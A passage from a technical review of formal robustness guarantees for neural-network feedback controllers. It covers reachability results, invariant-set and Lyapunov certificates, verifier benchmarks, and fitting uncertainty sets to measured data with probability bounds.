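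Lin and colleagues' first test case is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a turn rate. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centreline for 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on test images from a flight simulator, then computed bounds that cover different shares of those errors. They proved the aircraft safe from its starting position with bounds that cover up to 99.68 per cent of the errors, but the same controller was unsafe with bounds that cover 99.7 per cent.

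The 99.68 per cent figure describes errors on individual images. A run contains many images, so the figure is not the probability of a safe run. If the camera took one image per second and the errors were independent, about 6 per cent of 20-second runs would include an error outside the bounds. The proof would not apply to those runs, although the aircraft would not necessarily leave the runway.

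The second test is a lunar rover that drives among obstacles at 1 metre per second, controlled by either a conventional planner or a neural network trained to imitate it. With the headlights off, the rover's position error can grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. The tube is larger for the network, partly because the network imitates the planner imperfectly and partly because the bounds on its commands are loose. Lin and colleagues also used the method to compute how long the rover can drive in the dark from each state before it must switch on its headlights. It must switch them on slightly earlier with the network than with the planner.

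To compare the method with random testing, the researchers simulated the planner 10,000 times from each grid state with random errors. The estimates settled within the first 1,000 runs but missed many states from which the worst errors cause a collision, so stable estimates did not show that the simulations had found the worst case.

They also compared it with NNV 2.0, a tool that propagates sets, on a rover with one obstacle and fixed error bounds of 0.5 metres and 0.1 radians. NNV's tube had 1.9 times the volume for a horizon of 0.5 seconds and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds. NNV encloses the set in boxes at every step, and the excess volume accumulates, a problem known as the wrapping effect. A tighter setting reduced the ratio at one second from 2.4 to 2.0 but was too slow for longer horizons.

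The grid avoids this build-up but limits the method to systems with few state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million points, and the twelve of a quadrotor would need 10²⁴. The grid solution is also approximate, and Lin and colleagues give no bound on its numerical error. In the runway test, the grid points are 0.22 metres apart across the runway, so the threshold of 99.68 per cent may be imprecise. The method allows disturbances in the dynamics, but both tests omit them and treat the equations of motion as exact.

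### How much uncertainty the 2026 competition covers

The annual competition is the best public record of what the tools can verify. The 2026 competition ran four tools on twelve benchmark problems on the same hardware. The 2025 competition used the same problems and had five tools, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. The four returning tools solved essentially the same cases in both years, though JuliaReach became much faster on several.

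The controllers are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. Many starting sets are small too. In the attitude-control problem, each of the six state variables starts in a range only 0.01 wide. The quadrotor has a much larger starting set, in which three positions and three velocities can each vary by 0.4 in either direction.

The table shows the results that Sasaki and colleagues report. "Holds" means that the tool proved the specification, "violated" means that it found a counterexample, and a dash means that there is no result. The table omits VerticalCAS because its results depend on the pilot rule.

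| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | 6 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Cart with rotating weight, staying in a box | 4 | holds | holds | – | holds |
| Cart with rotating weight, reaching a goal (two controllers) | 4 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Unicycle | 4 | holds | holds | – | holds |
| Single pendulum | 2 | holds | holds | violated | holds |
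| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | unknown | holds | – | holds |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | 4 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | – | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | holds | holds | violated | holds |
| Quadrotor | 12 | holds | holds | – | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | – | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | holds | holds | – | unknown |
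| Navigation, robust training | 4 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | smaller start only | unknown | – | – |

No tool settled the docking or cart-pole problems for the full starting set. CORA verified the cart-pole after cutting each of the four starting ranges to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume. JuliaReach verified the quadrotor only after cutting six starting ranges to a hundredth of their width. CROWN-Reach verified the full quadrotor set in almost an hour by splitting it into 1,024 pieces, while CORA verified it in 33 seconds.

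Only one of the twelve problems contains a disturbance, and the competition's general form, ẋ = f(x, u), has no disturbance term. VerticalCAS includes pilot choices, but the tools fix them in advance. The other ten have uncertain starting states, but exact equations determine everything after that. None of the twelve specifies a range for a physical constant such as mass.

The exception is the unicycle, whose acceleration can be off by up to 0.0001. Over the full 10 seconds, this changes the speed by at most 0.001, a tenth of the width of the range of starting speeds. If the units are metres and seconds, a road that slopes by about one centimetre per kilometre would change the acceleration by that much.

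The treatment of time can introduce a much larger error than the disturbance. Akinwande and colleagues follow the competition's rule for discrete time, which calculates each new position from the speed at the start of the step. With the unicycle's step of 0.2 seconds and an acceleration of 1, this rule misplaces the car by 0.02 in one step, while the disturbance changes the speed by at most 0.00002.

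Such differences can change the result. Three tools proved the single pendulum safe in continuous time with a controller that holds each command between readings. When immrax let the controller act continuously, it found a violation. The specification also fails in the discrete-time version of Akinwande and colleagues. (The competition report is inconsistent about immrax on attitude control: the results table lists a violation, but the text describes a successful proof.) A proof with a disturbance set that covers these differences would apply to all three versions, but no such proof can exist for the pendulum, because two of the versions violate the specification.

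The "holds" entries therefore show that the tools can handle nonlinear plants and uncertain starting states, but they provide almost no evidence about how well the tools handle disturbances of realistic size.

### Choosing the bound

Robust proofs are often criticized because someone picks the disturbance set by hand. For example, the competition report gives no reason for the unicycle's bound of 0.0001. If the real disturbance is larger than the chosen bound, the proof does not apply.

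One reply is to compute instead the largest disturbance that the system can tolerate. In the example with |d| ≤ 0.2, the state always stays within 1.2 if |w| ≤ 0.36, because 0.7 · 1.2 + 0.36 = 1.2. If the factor is known exactly, the limit rises to 0.6. Engineers can compare these limits with what they know about the real system. Lin and colleagues similarly increase the error bound until the taxiing aircraft is no longer safe.

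This replaces a vague worry about the model with a specific claim that measurements can contradict, but it does not show that the claim is true. For the taxiing aircraft, the error data came from a simulator, so the comparison provides little evidence about a real camera in rain or low sun. Engineers can also fit the bound to measured behaviour from the start, but its validity then depends on whether the measurements are representative.

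Lin and colleagues argue that assuming a bounded additive error loses no generality, because the bound can always be made large enough to contain every error in deployment. This is true in principle, but a large bound only helps if the proof still succeeds with it, which is unlikely for errors as large as those from the racing car's reflected rays.

### When the worst case is too pessimistic

The other standing objection is that worst-case sets are often too large for a safety proof to succeed. A robust proof must cover the case where the most harmful disturbance occurs at every step, even though that may be extremely unlikely. In the rover simulations, random errors rarely caused the collisions that the worst errors could.

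The likelihood of the worst case depends on the type of error. Independent random noise seldom pushes in the same direction for long, but a wrong mass, a steady crosswind or a badly aligned camera does so all the time. In the first version of the example, the worst sequence is a constant push with a constant error in the plant's factor, and a modelling error might behave this way. With the aggressive controller, the worst sequence has to alternate in time with the overshoot, which is much less plausible. If engineers know that the error is constant, they can model it as constant and get a smaller set.

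Part of the excess also comes from the tools, and better methods can remove it, as the comparison with NNV shows. Training can help too. The navigation problem has two controllers, a standard one trained on single points and a set-trained one trained on whole sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the standard controller and 25 for the set-trained one, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained one. But easier verification doesn't guarantee a good result. The double pendulum's "more robust" controller violates its specification, which is stricter than the one for the "less robust" controller.

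Better tools cannot help when the true worst case is unsafe, as in the example with |w| ≤ 0.4. Engineers then need evidence for a smaller disturbance bound, a guarantee that holds only with a stated probability, or a different controller. For instance, the command u = −1.1x cuts the radius from 1 to 0.6 in one step under the same disturbances, but it multiplies every measurement error by 1.1 instead of 0.6. Lin and colleagues found the same tradeoff on the runway, where a controller reacted so strongly to its estimated sideways position that perception errors led it to steer the aircraft off the edge.

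## Guarantees without a time limit: invariant sets and robustness certificates

A reachability proof holds only up to its time horizon, so a guarantee without a time limit needs a different argument. That argument uses a set of states that contains every allowed start and no unsafe state, and a proof that no allowed disturbance can take the system out of the set in a single step. The system then never leaves the set, because each step starts inside it. The guarantee holds as long as the disturbances stay within their bounds.

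### One inequality for every step

Engineers usually describe such a set with a function V of the state, which is zero where the system should come to rest and positive everywhere else. The states with V(x) ≤ ρ, for a chosen number ρ, form a sublevel set of V. With x' as the next state, the set is invariant if

V(x') ≤ ρ for every x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed disturbance.

If V also falls at every step, it is a Lyapunov function, and the system converges to its resting state.

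The worked example had the closed loop x' = (0.5 + d)x + w, with unsafe states beyond 1.2. Let |d| ≤ δ and |w| ≤ W, and take V(x) = |x|. From any state with |x| ≤ c, the next state is at most (0.5 + δ)c + W from zero, so the interval from −c to c is invariant if

(0.5 + δ)c + W ≤ c.

For c = 1.2 and δ = 0.2, this allows W up to 0.36, the same limit as before. In general, the largest allowed push is (0.5 − δ)c, which shrinks as the factor becomes less certain and reaches zero at δ = 0.5.

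With W = 0.3, V falls whenever |x| is above 1, since 0.7|x| + 0.3 is then less than |x|. V can rise when |x| is below 1, as when a push moves the state from 0 to 0.3. A state that starts at 1.2 is therefore within 1.14 of 0 after one step and within 1.098 after two, and this bound keeps shrinking towards 1. Control theorists call this property ultimate boundedness. It is usually the most that anyone can prove under a disturbance that never stops.

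The check covers a single step, so surplus cannot build up. Plain intervals raised a false alarm in the original example, but here they can prove the set invariant for W = 0.3 if the range from −1.2 to 1.2 is cut into 24 equal pieces. On the outermost piece, from 1.1 to 1.2, the plant contributes at most 1.32, the command at most −0.66, the error in the factor 0.24 and the push 0.3. The total is 1.2, which is just within the limit.

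The difficulty is finding V. Suppose each step rotates a two-variable state by 45 degrees about zero and shrinks it by 10 per cent. Every disc around zero is invariant, but the square with both variables between −1 and 1 is not, because each corner lands on an axis 1.27 from zero, outside the square. A check based on the square would fail although the system is stable.

### Bounded pushes, bounded energy and unmodelled parts

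The inequality above certifies robust invariance. It limits how far the state can go under any disturbance that stays in the disturbance set, whatever its cause or timing. It does not show how strongly the system reacts to disturbances smaller than the bound.

Dissipativity fills that gap by comparing energies, where the energy of a signal is the sum of its squares over time. Let y be an output that should stay small, such as a position error. The certificate is a function V, here called a storage function, with

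V(x') − V(x) ≤ γ²w² − y²

for every state and disturbance. Adding this up over all the steps cancels the intermediate values of V. Since V is never negative, the energy of y is at most γ² times the energy of w, plus V at the start. The number γ is called a gain bound.

For x' = 0.5x + w and y = x, the storage function V = 2x² proves that the gain is at most 2. The right side of the inequality minus the left is 2(w − 0.5x)², which is never negative. No smaller bound is possible, because the state converges to 2w when w is constant.

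A gain bound alone is a poor safety guarantee. A push of up to 0.3 lasting 100 steps has an energy of up to 9. For a system starting at zero, the bound then allows a state energy of up to 36, and so a single excursion to 6, although the state never actually exceeds 0.6. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) therefore requires both an invariant set and the energy inequality inside it.

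Quadratic constraints describe parts of the system that nobody has modelled. Suppose such a part receives a signal v and adds a signal q to the plant. Engineers may not know its equations but may know that

α²v² − q² ≥ 0,

meaning that q is never more than α times as large as v. The certificate must then hold for every q that satisfies the constraint. If the motor in the example delivers anything between 75 and 125 per cent of the command −0.6x, then α is 0.25 and the next state lies between 0.35x and 0.65x, so |x| still falls. The same conclusion holds for any α below about 0.83.

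### Noise, wrong constants and delay

This constraint covers an error that scales with the command, even if the scaling factor changes at every step. It allows no error when the command is zero, so it does not cover wind, which still pushes then, or delay. If the command drops from 0.6 to 0, a motor that lags by one step still delivers 0.6.

Treating the delay as an additive disturbance does not help either. Within |x| ≤ 1.2 the command ranges from −0.72 to 0.72, so a late command can differ from the current one by as much as 1.44. The loop tolerates a disturbance of only 0.6, even when the plant's factor is known exactly. Yet the delayed loop works, and when it starts at 1 with no earlier command, the state goes to 1.1, 0.61 and 0.01, and its later swings die out.

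An integral quadratic constraint limits a sum over time instead of each moment separately, and it can weight fast and slow signals differently. For example, a one-step delay hardly alters a slowly changing command, but it can produce an error twice as large as a command that flips sign at every step. The loop turns a slow error into a command 1.2 times as large and responds less to fast errors. At any single frequency, the product of these two gains is at most 0.8, so errors die out, and the constraint can capture this. Multiplying the two worst cases gives 2.4, which suggests that errors could grow on each trip round the loop, because it combines gains from different frequencies.

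*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses these constraints for delay, actuator saturation and neglected dynamics. It assumes the unmodelled part returns zero when its input is zero, so noise and wind have to enter as a separate disturbance.

*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) points out that if the equations depend linearly on unknown constants such as mass, it is enough to check V at the constants' extreme values. In the example, these are d = −0.2 and d = 0.2.

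### Training, searching for counterexamples and verifying

For simple plants, engineers can write the Lyapunov function V by hand or compute it with standard solvers. For a nonlinear plant with a neural-network controller, researchers increasingly make V a neural network too and train the two together. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) traces this approach to a loop between a learner, which proposes a controller and a Lyapunov function, and a falsifier, which searches for states where the proposal fails. Junnarkar and colleagues use a version of this approach.

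1. Start with a controller and a quadratic V from a conventional design method.
2. Draw random states, disturbances and unmodelled signals, and adjust both networks to reduce any violation of the inequalities.
3. Search for counterexamples by moving points in the direction that makes the inequalities fail, and train on the worst points found. Violations can occupy regions so thin that random sampling misses them.
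4. When the search has found nothing for several rounds, simulate trajectories from outside the current region and extend it to cover those that converge.
5. Once the region stops growing, freeze the networks and run a verifier to find the largest ρ for which it can prove the inequalities.

Only the last step produces a proof. Failing to find a counterexample is evidence that the certificate is valid, but the search, like random simulation, can miss one.

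Junnarkar and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a verifier that proves a function F is positive everywhere in a box. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the verifier first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it uses linear bounds with branch and bound, as CLIPPER does, and can process tens of thousands of parts of the box at once on a graphics processor. F can combine the controller, the plant and V.

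A sublevel set is rarely a box, so Li and colleagues recommend checking that at every point of the box, either V(x) is above ρ or the condition holds. They warn that proving the condition on the whole box and then looking for an invariant set inside it often fails for valid certificates, because the condition need not hold in the corners.

### The trouble near the equilibrium

At the resting state, V(x') − V(x) is zero, so V cannot fall there. Near that state, V falls very little. With x' = 0.5x and V = x², the drop per step is 0.75x², which is 0.000075 at x = 0.01. Any box that contains zero remains inconclusive however often the verifier splits it.

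The example code of Li and colleagues treats a condition as met if it fails by less than 10⁻⁶. Junnarkar and colleagues do not check points where the squares of the state, disturbance and unmodelled signal add up to less than about 0.001. This hardly matters for invariance, because one short step from such a point cannot reach the edge of the set. But their theorem also requires the energy inequality to hold at those points, so the numerical check leaves a small gap in the proof.

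Wei and colleagues exclude a ball around the equilibrium and prove only ultimate boundedness. Under a persistent disturbance, they would be limited to this result even if they included the ball. For systems without such disturbances, Hu and colleagues prove stability near the equilibrium as well. They use a general-purpose solver outside a small ball around the equilibrium. Inside the ball, they replace the system with its linear approximation and prove stability analytically.

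### A pendulum with a disturbed or uncertain motor

Junnarkar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that a motor must balance upright. The plant has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and the controller has two internal states and eight neurons. The motor can produce 0.75 newton metres, barely enough to hold the pendulum horizontal.

In one experiment, a disturbance torque of up to 0.075 newton metres acts on the pendulum, and the certificate consists of an invariant set and a gain bound. In the other, the motor's torque can be off by up to 25 per cent at any moment, and the certificate proves stability. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total time for training and verification.

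| Method | Disturbance torque: area | Time | Uncertain motor: area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| Same controller, trained V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| Trained controller and V | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The best certified region is 78 times the size of the baseline's in the first experiment and 10 times in the second. Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. With the same controller and V, replacing the matrix inequalities with α,β-CROWN enlarged the region by a factor of 51 in the first experiment, and training then enlarged it by a further factor of 1.5. The baseline certifies a smaller region because it can handle only linear equations and quadratic constraints. It uses quadratic constraints to bound the sine in the pendulum's equation and the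 motor's torque limit, as if these known functions were unknown.

Junnarkar and colleagues count a pendulum state towards the certified area if V is small enough for at least one internal state of the controller, so the guarantee applies only if the controller starts in a suitable internal state. The gain bound, with γ set to 100, is so loose that it adds little useful information to the invariant set in this experiment. Under a constant torque of 0.075 newton metres, it allows the state's distance from upright to average 7.5, and an angle of 7.5 radians is more than a full turn.

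Neither experiment combines the two kinds of error, so no certificate covers a pendulum with both a disturbance torque and an uncertain motor. In both experiments, mass, length and friction are known exactly. The proofs apply to a model that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds using a simple approximation (Euler's method), and they do not bound the error this introduces.

### Six systems with up to eight state variables

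Wei and colleagues work in continuous time, where the condition is that V falls at a minimum rate outside the excluded ball. If G is the matrix through which the disturbance enters and ε(x) is the bound on its size at state x, they require

∇V · f(x, u) + |Gᵀ∇V| ε(x) ≤ −ω(x) whenever |x| ≥ μ.

Here ∇V is the gradient of V, ω(x) is the required rate and μ is the radius of the ball. The second term is the fastest rise in V that any allowed disturbance can cause. Because a formula gives this worst case, the verifier has to search only over states, not disturbances.

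Both V and the controller are Lipschitz networks, whose weights are restricted so that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. For V, the restriction also gives bounds on the second and third derivatives. These limit how far V can curve away from its value at the centre of a box, so the verifier can settle larger boxes. If the verifier uses only bounds on the slope, the worst-case number of boxes grows like (1/tolerance)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. Bounds on the second derivatives reduce the exponent to n/2.

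The table shows results for the smallest version of V, which has two layers. The time listed is for checking that V falls, which takes by far the longest of the three checks for the larger systems. The last column shows how much of the box of states under study was certified.

| System | State variables | Disturbance covered | μ | Time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | torque of 0.1 N m, plus friction | 0.3 | 0.7 s | 72% |
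| Unicycle on a circular path | 2 | turn rate of 0.1 per second | 0.2 | 1.9 s | 62% |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 s | 40% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | friction force of 0.02 N | 0.05 | 13 s | 5% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | 0.12 | 8 min | – |
| Robot arm | 8 | vertical force of 0.025 N | 0.24 | 9.5 h | – |

The regions are larger than those for a standard linear controller, which reached 23 per cent for the pendulum and 0.2 per cent for the cart-pole. But the disturbances for the larger systems are tiny. The quadrotor weighs 2 kilograms, so its "wind" is a force of 0.006 newtons, the weight of about 0.6 grams. The force on the robot arm equals the weight of about 2.5 grams. The proofs show that the method can handle a disturbance in six or eight dimensions, but they don't show that these machines would withstand realistic disturbances.

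The excluded balls are also large. The pendulum's ball has a radius of 0.3, so the proof does not show that the pendulum settles within 17 degrees of upright. In simulations from the edge of the certified region, the state settled to within 0.05 after about 10 seconds on average. For the robot arm, μ is nearly half the allowed range of some joint angles.

The search is also slightly inexact, because it can report success when its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. For the quadrotor and the arm, the required rate ω(x) is only 10⁻⁶ times the distance from equilibrium, so a search that ended this way would not strictly prove that V falls.

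Wei and colleagues compared their verifier with two others. dReal, which runs on CPUs, had not finished checking the cart-pole's decrease condition after four hours. α,β-CROWN verified this condition for the pendulum in 4 seconds but failed with numerical or internal errors on the other five systems. These errors may partly reflect how the formulas were written, since α,β-CROWN worked for Junnarkar and colleagues, but they show that these verifiers do not yet work reliably on every problem.

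### Deep networks around a linear plant

The networks in these two studies are small. Wang and colleagues address deeper networks, for plants with linear equations. They bound the incremental gain, which compares two runs of the same system. The energy of the difference between the outputs is at most γ² times the energy of the difference between the disturbances, plus a term for different starting states. Comparing runs does not require a known resting state, which constant terms in a network can shift or remove.

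The most precise version of the method uses one quadratic constraint per neuron and combines them in one matrix inequality. A small-gain test needs much less computation because it describes the whole network only by its Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the output can change per unit change in the input. In the worked example this constant is 0.6, so the test must allow for the command +0.6x as well as −0.6x. Adding +0.6x to the plant's 1.1x gives 1.7x, the same false alarm that plain intervals produced.

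Wang and colleagues' method lies between the two. It splits the large inequality into one part for the plant and one for the network, linked by a few matrices instead of a single number. It processes the network layer by layer, then adjusts the two parts in turn. The final inequalities depend on the size of the plant and the last two layers, not on the network's depth.

The tests used two invented plants, with one and five state variables, controlled by networks with 50 neurons per layer. For the one-variable plant and 20 layers, the full inequality gave a gain bound of 6.48, the new method 6.51 and the best small-gain test 7.40. From 80 layers on, the full inequality needed more than the laptop's 16 gigabytes of memory. With 5,000 layers, the new method gave a bound of 6.92 within an hour, compared with 7.61 for the small-gain test. For the five-variable plant at that depth, the new method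 gave 7.72 and the small-gain test 10.29.

Their most realistic example is a spacecraft docking with another. The plant has four state variables, the network has two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and each thruster's force can be off by 5 per cent. The full inequality gave a gain bound of 1.15, the new method 1.23 and the small-gain test 1.79. Because the equations are linear, these bounds apply to disturbances of any size. However, the model doesn't limit thrust, and a real spacecraft would reach its thrust limit under large disturbances.

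In this example, a conventional controller already stabilises the spacecraft and the network only adds a correction. The method requires the system to be stable without the network. Its constraints allow every neuron to have any slope between 0 and 1, including neurons whose output is always zero, so the certificate must also cover the case where the whole network outputs zero. The method therefore cannot certify the worked example, where the state drifts away from zero without the network.

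Incremental convergence means that any two runs approach each other when there is no outside disturbance. It does not guarantee that they come to rest. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample in which an unmodelled part changes over time, so all runs converge to one another but keep moving.

### Certified regions and working controllers

A state outside a certified region is not necessarily unsafe. In Junnarkar and colleagues' first experiment, training V while keeping the controller fixed increased the certified area from 8.2 to 10.8. The earlier certificate had therefore covered at most 76 per cent of the region where that controller works, and the one from matrix inequalities had covered less than 2 per cent. Nobody has computed the true region, so the remaining gap is unknown. After both networks were trained, the search for counterexamples found none in a region of area 13.1, while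 the verifier could certify an area of 12.5. This small difference shows that the verifier misses little of what a given V could certify, but a different V might certify more.

The growth in computing time is harder to avoid. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the decrease check took about 68 times as long with eight state variables as with six. They acknowledge that verification can become intractable as dimensions increase. Wang and colleagues avoid this growth only by requiring a linear plant.

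In all three studies, the controller receives the exact state of the plant. This matters most for controllers that react strongly to small changes in the state. Wei and colleagues allow the cart-pole's command to change by up to 84 newtons per unit of change in the state. A measurement error of 0.001 could change the force by 0.084 newtons, four times the friction that the proof covers. Wei and colleagues suggest filtering the measurements, but their proof does not include a filter.

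None of the studies tested a certified controller on hardware, so these certificates have no equivalent of the racing-car trials. Most of the examples involve holding a system near a resting state or a fixed path. Avoiding another aircraft is a different kind of task, in which the safe set must account for whatever the other aircraft might do.

The three studies also take their bounds on the modelling error as given. Hu and colleagues instead start from measured data. They assume that every term in the true equations is in a known list of functions, and estimate how much each function contributes. This recovers the true equations if the measurements are exact and sufficiently varied. When the measurements are imperfect, many models fit the data, and the certificate has to hold for all of them.

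## Fitting the uncertainty set to measured behaviour

Engineers can derive the bounds on the modelling error from data by comparing the model's predictions with measurements and making the disturbance set just large enough to cover the differences. In the worked example, the model predicts x' = 1.1x + u, and the residual at each measured step is the real next state minus the predicted one. If no residual exceeds 0.31 in magnitude, engineers can set the bound on the push w to 0.31. The proof then succeeds, because the closed loop tolerates pushes of up to 0.6 when the factor 1.1 is exact.

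There are two main ways to fit an uncertainty set to measured behaviour. Conformance methods fit sets of disturbances, noise and starting states so that the model covers the recorded runs. Gap functions bound the one-step difference between a simple model and either a detailed simulator or a real robot. None of the studies below puts a neural-network controller in the loop, and several never compare the model with hardware.

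### What it means for a model to cover a system

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three conformance relations, ordered from weakest to strongest. In the paper, an output is a quantity that the sensors measure, and a trace is the sequence of outputs in one run.

- Reachset conformance: at every time step, the model's set of possible outputs contains every output that the real system can produce from the same start and commands. If the model can never produce an output above some limit, neither can the real system.
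- Trace conformance: the model can reproduce every whole trace of the real system. This also transfers properties that link different times, such as "whenever the arm slows down, it stops within a second".
- Simulation conformance: the model can reproduce the states and the outputs together. This also transfers properties of states that do not appear in the outputs, but engineers need measurements of the full state to establish it.

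All three definitions fix the commands in advance, whereas a controller computes them from measurements. This makes a big difference for reachset conformance. Suppose the push on the real plant can change at every step, up to 0.4 in either direction, while the model assumes one constant push per run. With fixed commands, a changing push has the most effect when it keeps the same value, so the two have the same range of possible states at every step and the model is reachset-conformant. Under the aggressive controller from the earlier example, u = −1.6x, the model starts from zero and never gets further than 0.4 from it, but alternating pushes can take the real plant almost to 0.8. The real plant could therefore break a limit of 0.5 even though a correct proof shows that the model stays within it.

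Trace conformance excludes this case, since a model with a constant push cannot reproduce a run where the push changes. If the model can reproduce every trace for every sequence of commands, it can also reproduce every closed-loop run, because a controller that receives the same outputs issues the same commands. With a reachset-conformant model, engineers have to run the tests with the controller in the loop, or let the push take a new value at each step of the proof.

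### Earlier work on robots and vehicles

An older approach, set-membership identification, assumes a bound on the noise and looks for all parameter values that fit every measurement. Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021), in *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, note that on real robot arms, often no parameter value fits. Researchers have then enlarged the assumed bounds by hand or dropped measurements as outliers, although those outliers may be the most important data for a safety proof.

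Liu and colleagues instead look for the model with the smallest reachable sets that contain all the measurements. For linear models, they subtract the model's undisturbed prediction from each measurement. The deviations from all the tests then have to fit into one reachable set per time step, so the optimisation takes much less computation. They apply the method to conventional tracking controllers for robots to bound the errors in tracking and estimated velocity, and to check that the commands stay within their limits.

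Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, extended the approach to nonlinear models and to models learned entirely from data, and fitted a model of a real vehicle. They acknowledge that the approach's main limit is that a finite set of measurements can confirm conformance for the recorded runs but cannot prove it for others.

### ConfID: fitting the sets by linear programming

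ConfID, which Lützow and colleagues introduced in 2026, handles all three relations and adds a probability bound for unseen runs. Engineers supply a nominal model and decide which quantities are uncertain, such as the starting state, commands, disturbances or sensor noise. They also specify the shape of each uncertainty set as a zonotope, and ConfID computes how far to stretch it.

1. Simulate the nominal model for each recorded run, and replace the model by its linear approximation around that simulated path.
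2. For each run, require that some choice of the uncertain quantities, within their stretched sets, makes the approximation match the measurements exactly.
3. Among all scale factors that meet this requirement for every run, choose those that give the smallest sets of possible outputs.
4. Add a further disturbance to the original model, large enough to cancel any error in the linear approximation.

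The relations differ only in the second step. Reachset conformance allows a different choice of values for the uncertain quantities to match each time step. Trace conformance requires one choice to reproduce the whole run. Simulation conformance treats each transition separately, starting from the measured state. In all three cases the constraints are linear in the scale factors, so standard software can solve the problem quickly.

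The worked example shows how the method attributes error to d and w. Let the model be x' = (1.1 + d)x + u + w, with |d| ≤ a and |w| ≤ b, and suppose the data contain a residual of 0.05 at x = 0 and one of 0.25 at x = 1. The first requires b ≥ 0.05 and the second requires a + b ≥ 0.25. If |x| is typically 0.5, the typical spread is 0.5a + b, which has a minimum of 0.15 at a = 0.2 and b = 0.05. Attributing all the error to w would require b = 0.25 and give a spread of 0.25 at every x.

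The fourth step matters most for simulation conformance. In a test on a simulated quadrotor, Lützow and colleagues increased the errors in the target system from a quarter to four times their normal size. Without the extra disturbance, the share of runs that the nonlinear model could reproduce fell from about 90 to 70 per cent. With the disturbance, the model reproduced all the training runs and about 96 per cent of new ones, but its sets grew by 7 to 30 per cent.

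### How many runs a guarantee needs

Scenario theory, a branch of optimisation theory, bounds the violation rate, which is the probability that a new run falls outside the fitted set. When the set has a single scale factor, each possible run needs some minimum scale before the model covers it, and the fitted scale is the largest that any of the N recorded runs needed. A share ε of all possible runs need a scale above some threshold. The violation rate exceeds ε only if the fitted scale is below that threshold, which means every recorded run needed a scale below it. For independent runs, this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ.

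With 299 runs and ε = 0.01, this comes to just under 5 per cent, so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that at most 1 per cent of future runs will violate the fitted set. The confidence is below 100 per cent because the recorded runs may have been unusually mild. A proof that uses the fitted set applies to every future run except those that violate the set.

With d scale factors, as many as d runs can determine the fit. The chance that the violation rate exceeds ε is then at most

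Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. This is the probability of seeing fewer than d violations in N runs when each has probability ε. On average over possible data sets, the violation rate is at most d/(N + 1).

The table gives the number of runs needed for 95 per cent confidence. The last three rows correspond to ConfID's tests of reachset and trace conformance.

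| Scale factors | Runs for a violation rate of at most 5% | Runs for at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 299 |
| 5 (pendulum) | 181 | 913 |
| 7 (industrial robot) | 234 | 1,182 |
| 16 (quadrotor) | about 460 | about 2,300 |

The bound holds for any distribution of errors, but the recorded runs must be independent and come from the same conditions as the runs in which engineers will use the model. It therefore does not cover a new payload, a worn joint or a different season.

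### Tests on two simulated systems and an industrial robot

Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on a pendulum, a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, and recordings from a KUKA KR300, a six-joint industrial arm. They used simulators in place of a real pendulum and quadrotor. The simulated pendulum was 5 per cent longer than its model, and the simulated quadrotor had 5 per cent more mass and rotational inertia than its model.

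To check the probability bound, the pendulum model was fitted 2,400 times on different data. In 5 of the fits, the coverage (the share of new runs that the model covers) was below the level guaranteed with 99 per cent confidence. The bound allows up to 24 such fits, so it held.

They then fitted each system 50 times, with 200 runs each time. On the pendulum, ConfID's models covered 98 or 99 per cent of new runs for the relation they targeted. On the quadrotor, the trace-conformant models covered 97 per cent and the simulation-conformant ones 98 per cent, compared with guaranteed averages of 92 and 95 per cent. The reachset-conformant robot models covered about 98 per cent.

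Reachset conformance is a weaker relation than trace conformance, but the models fitted for it had sets of nearly the same size. They also reproduced none of the unseen traces, so they are unsafe to connect to a controller without further precautions. Simulation conformance required larger sets, which on the quadrotor were 1.67 times as wide in each direction, or about 2.8 times the area.

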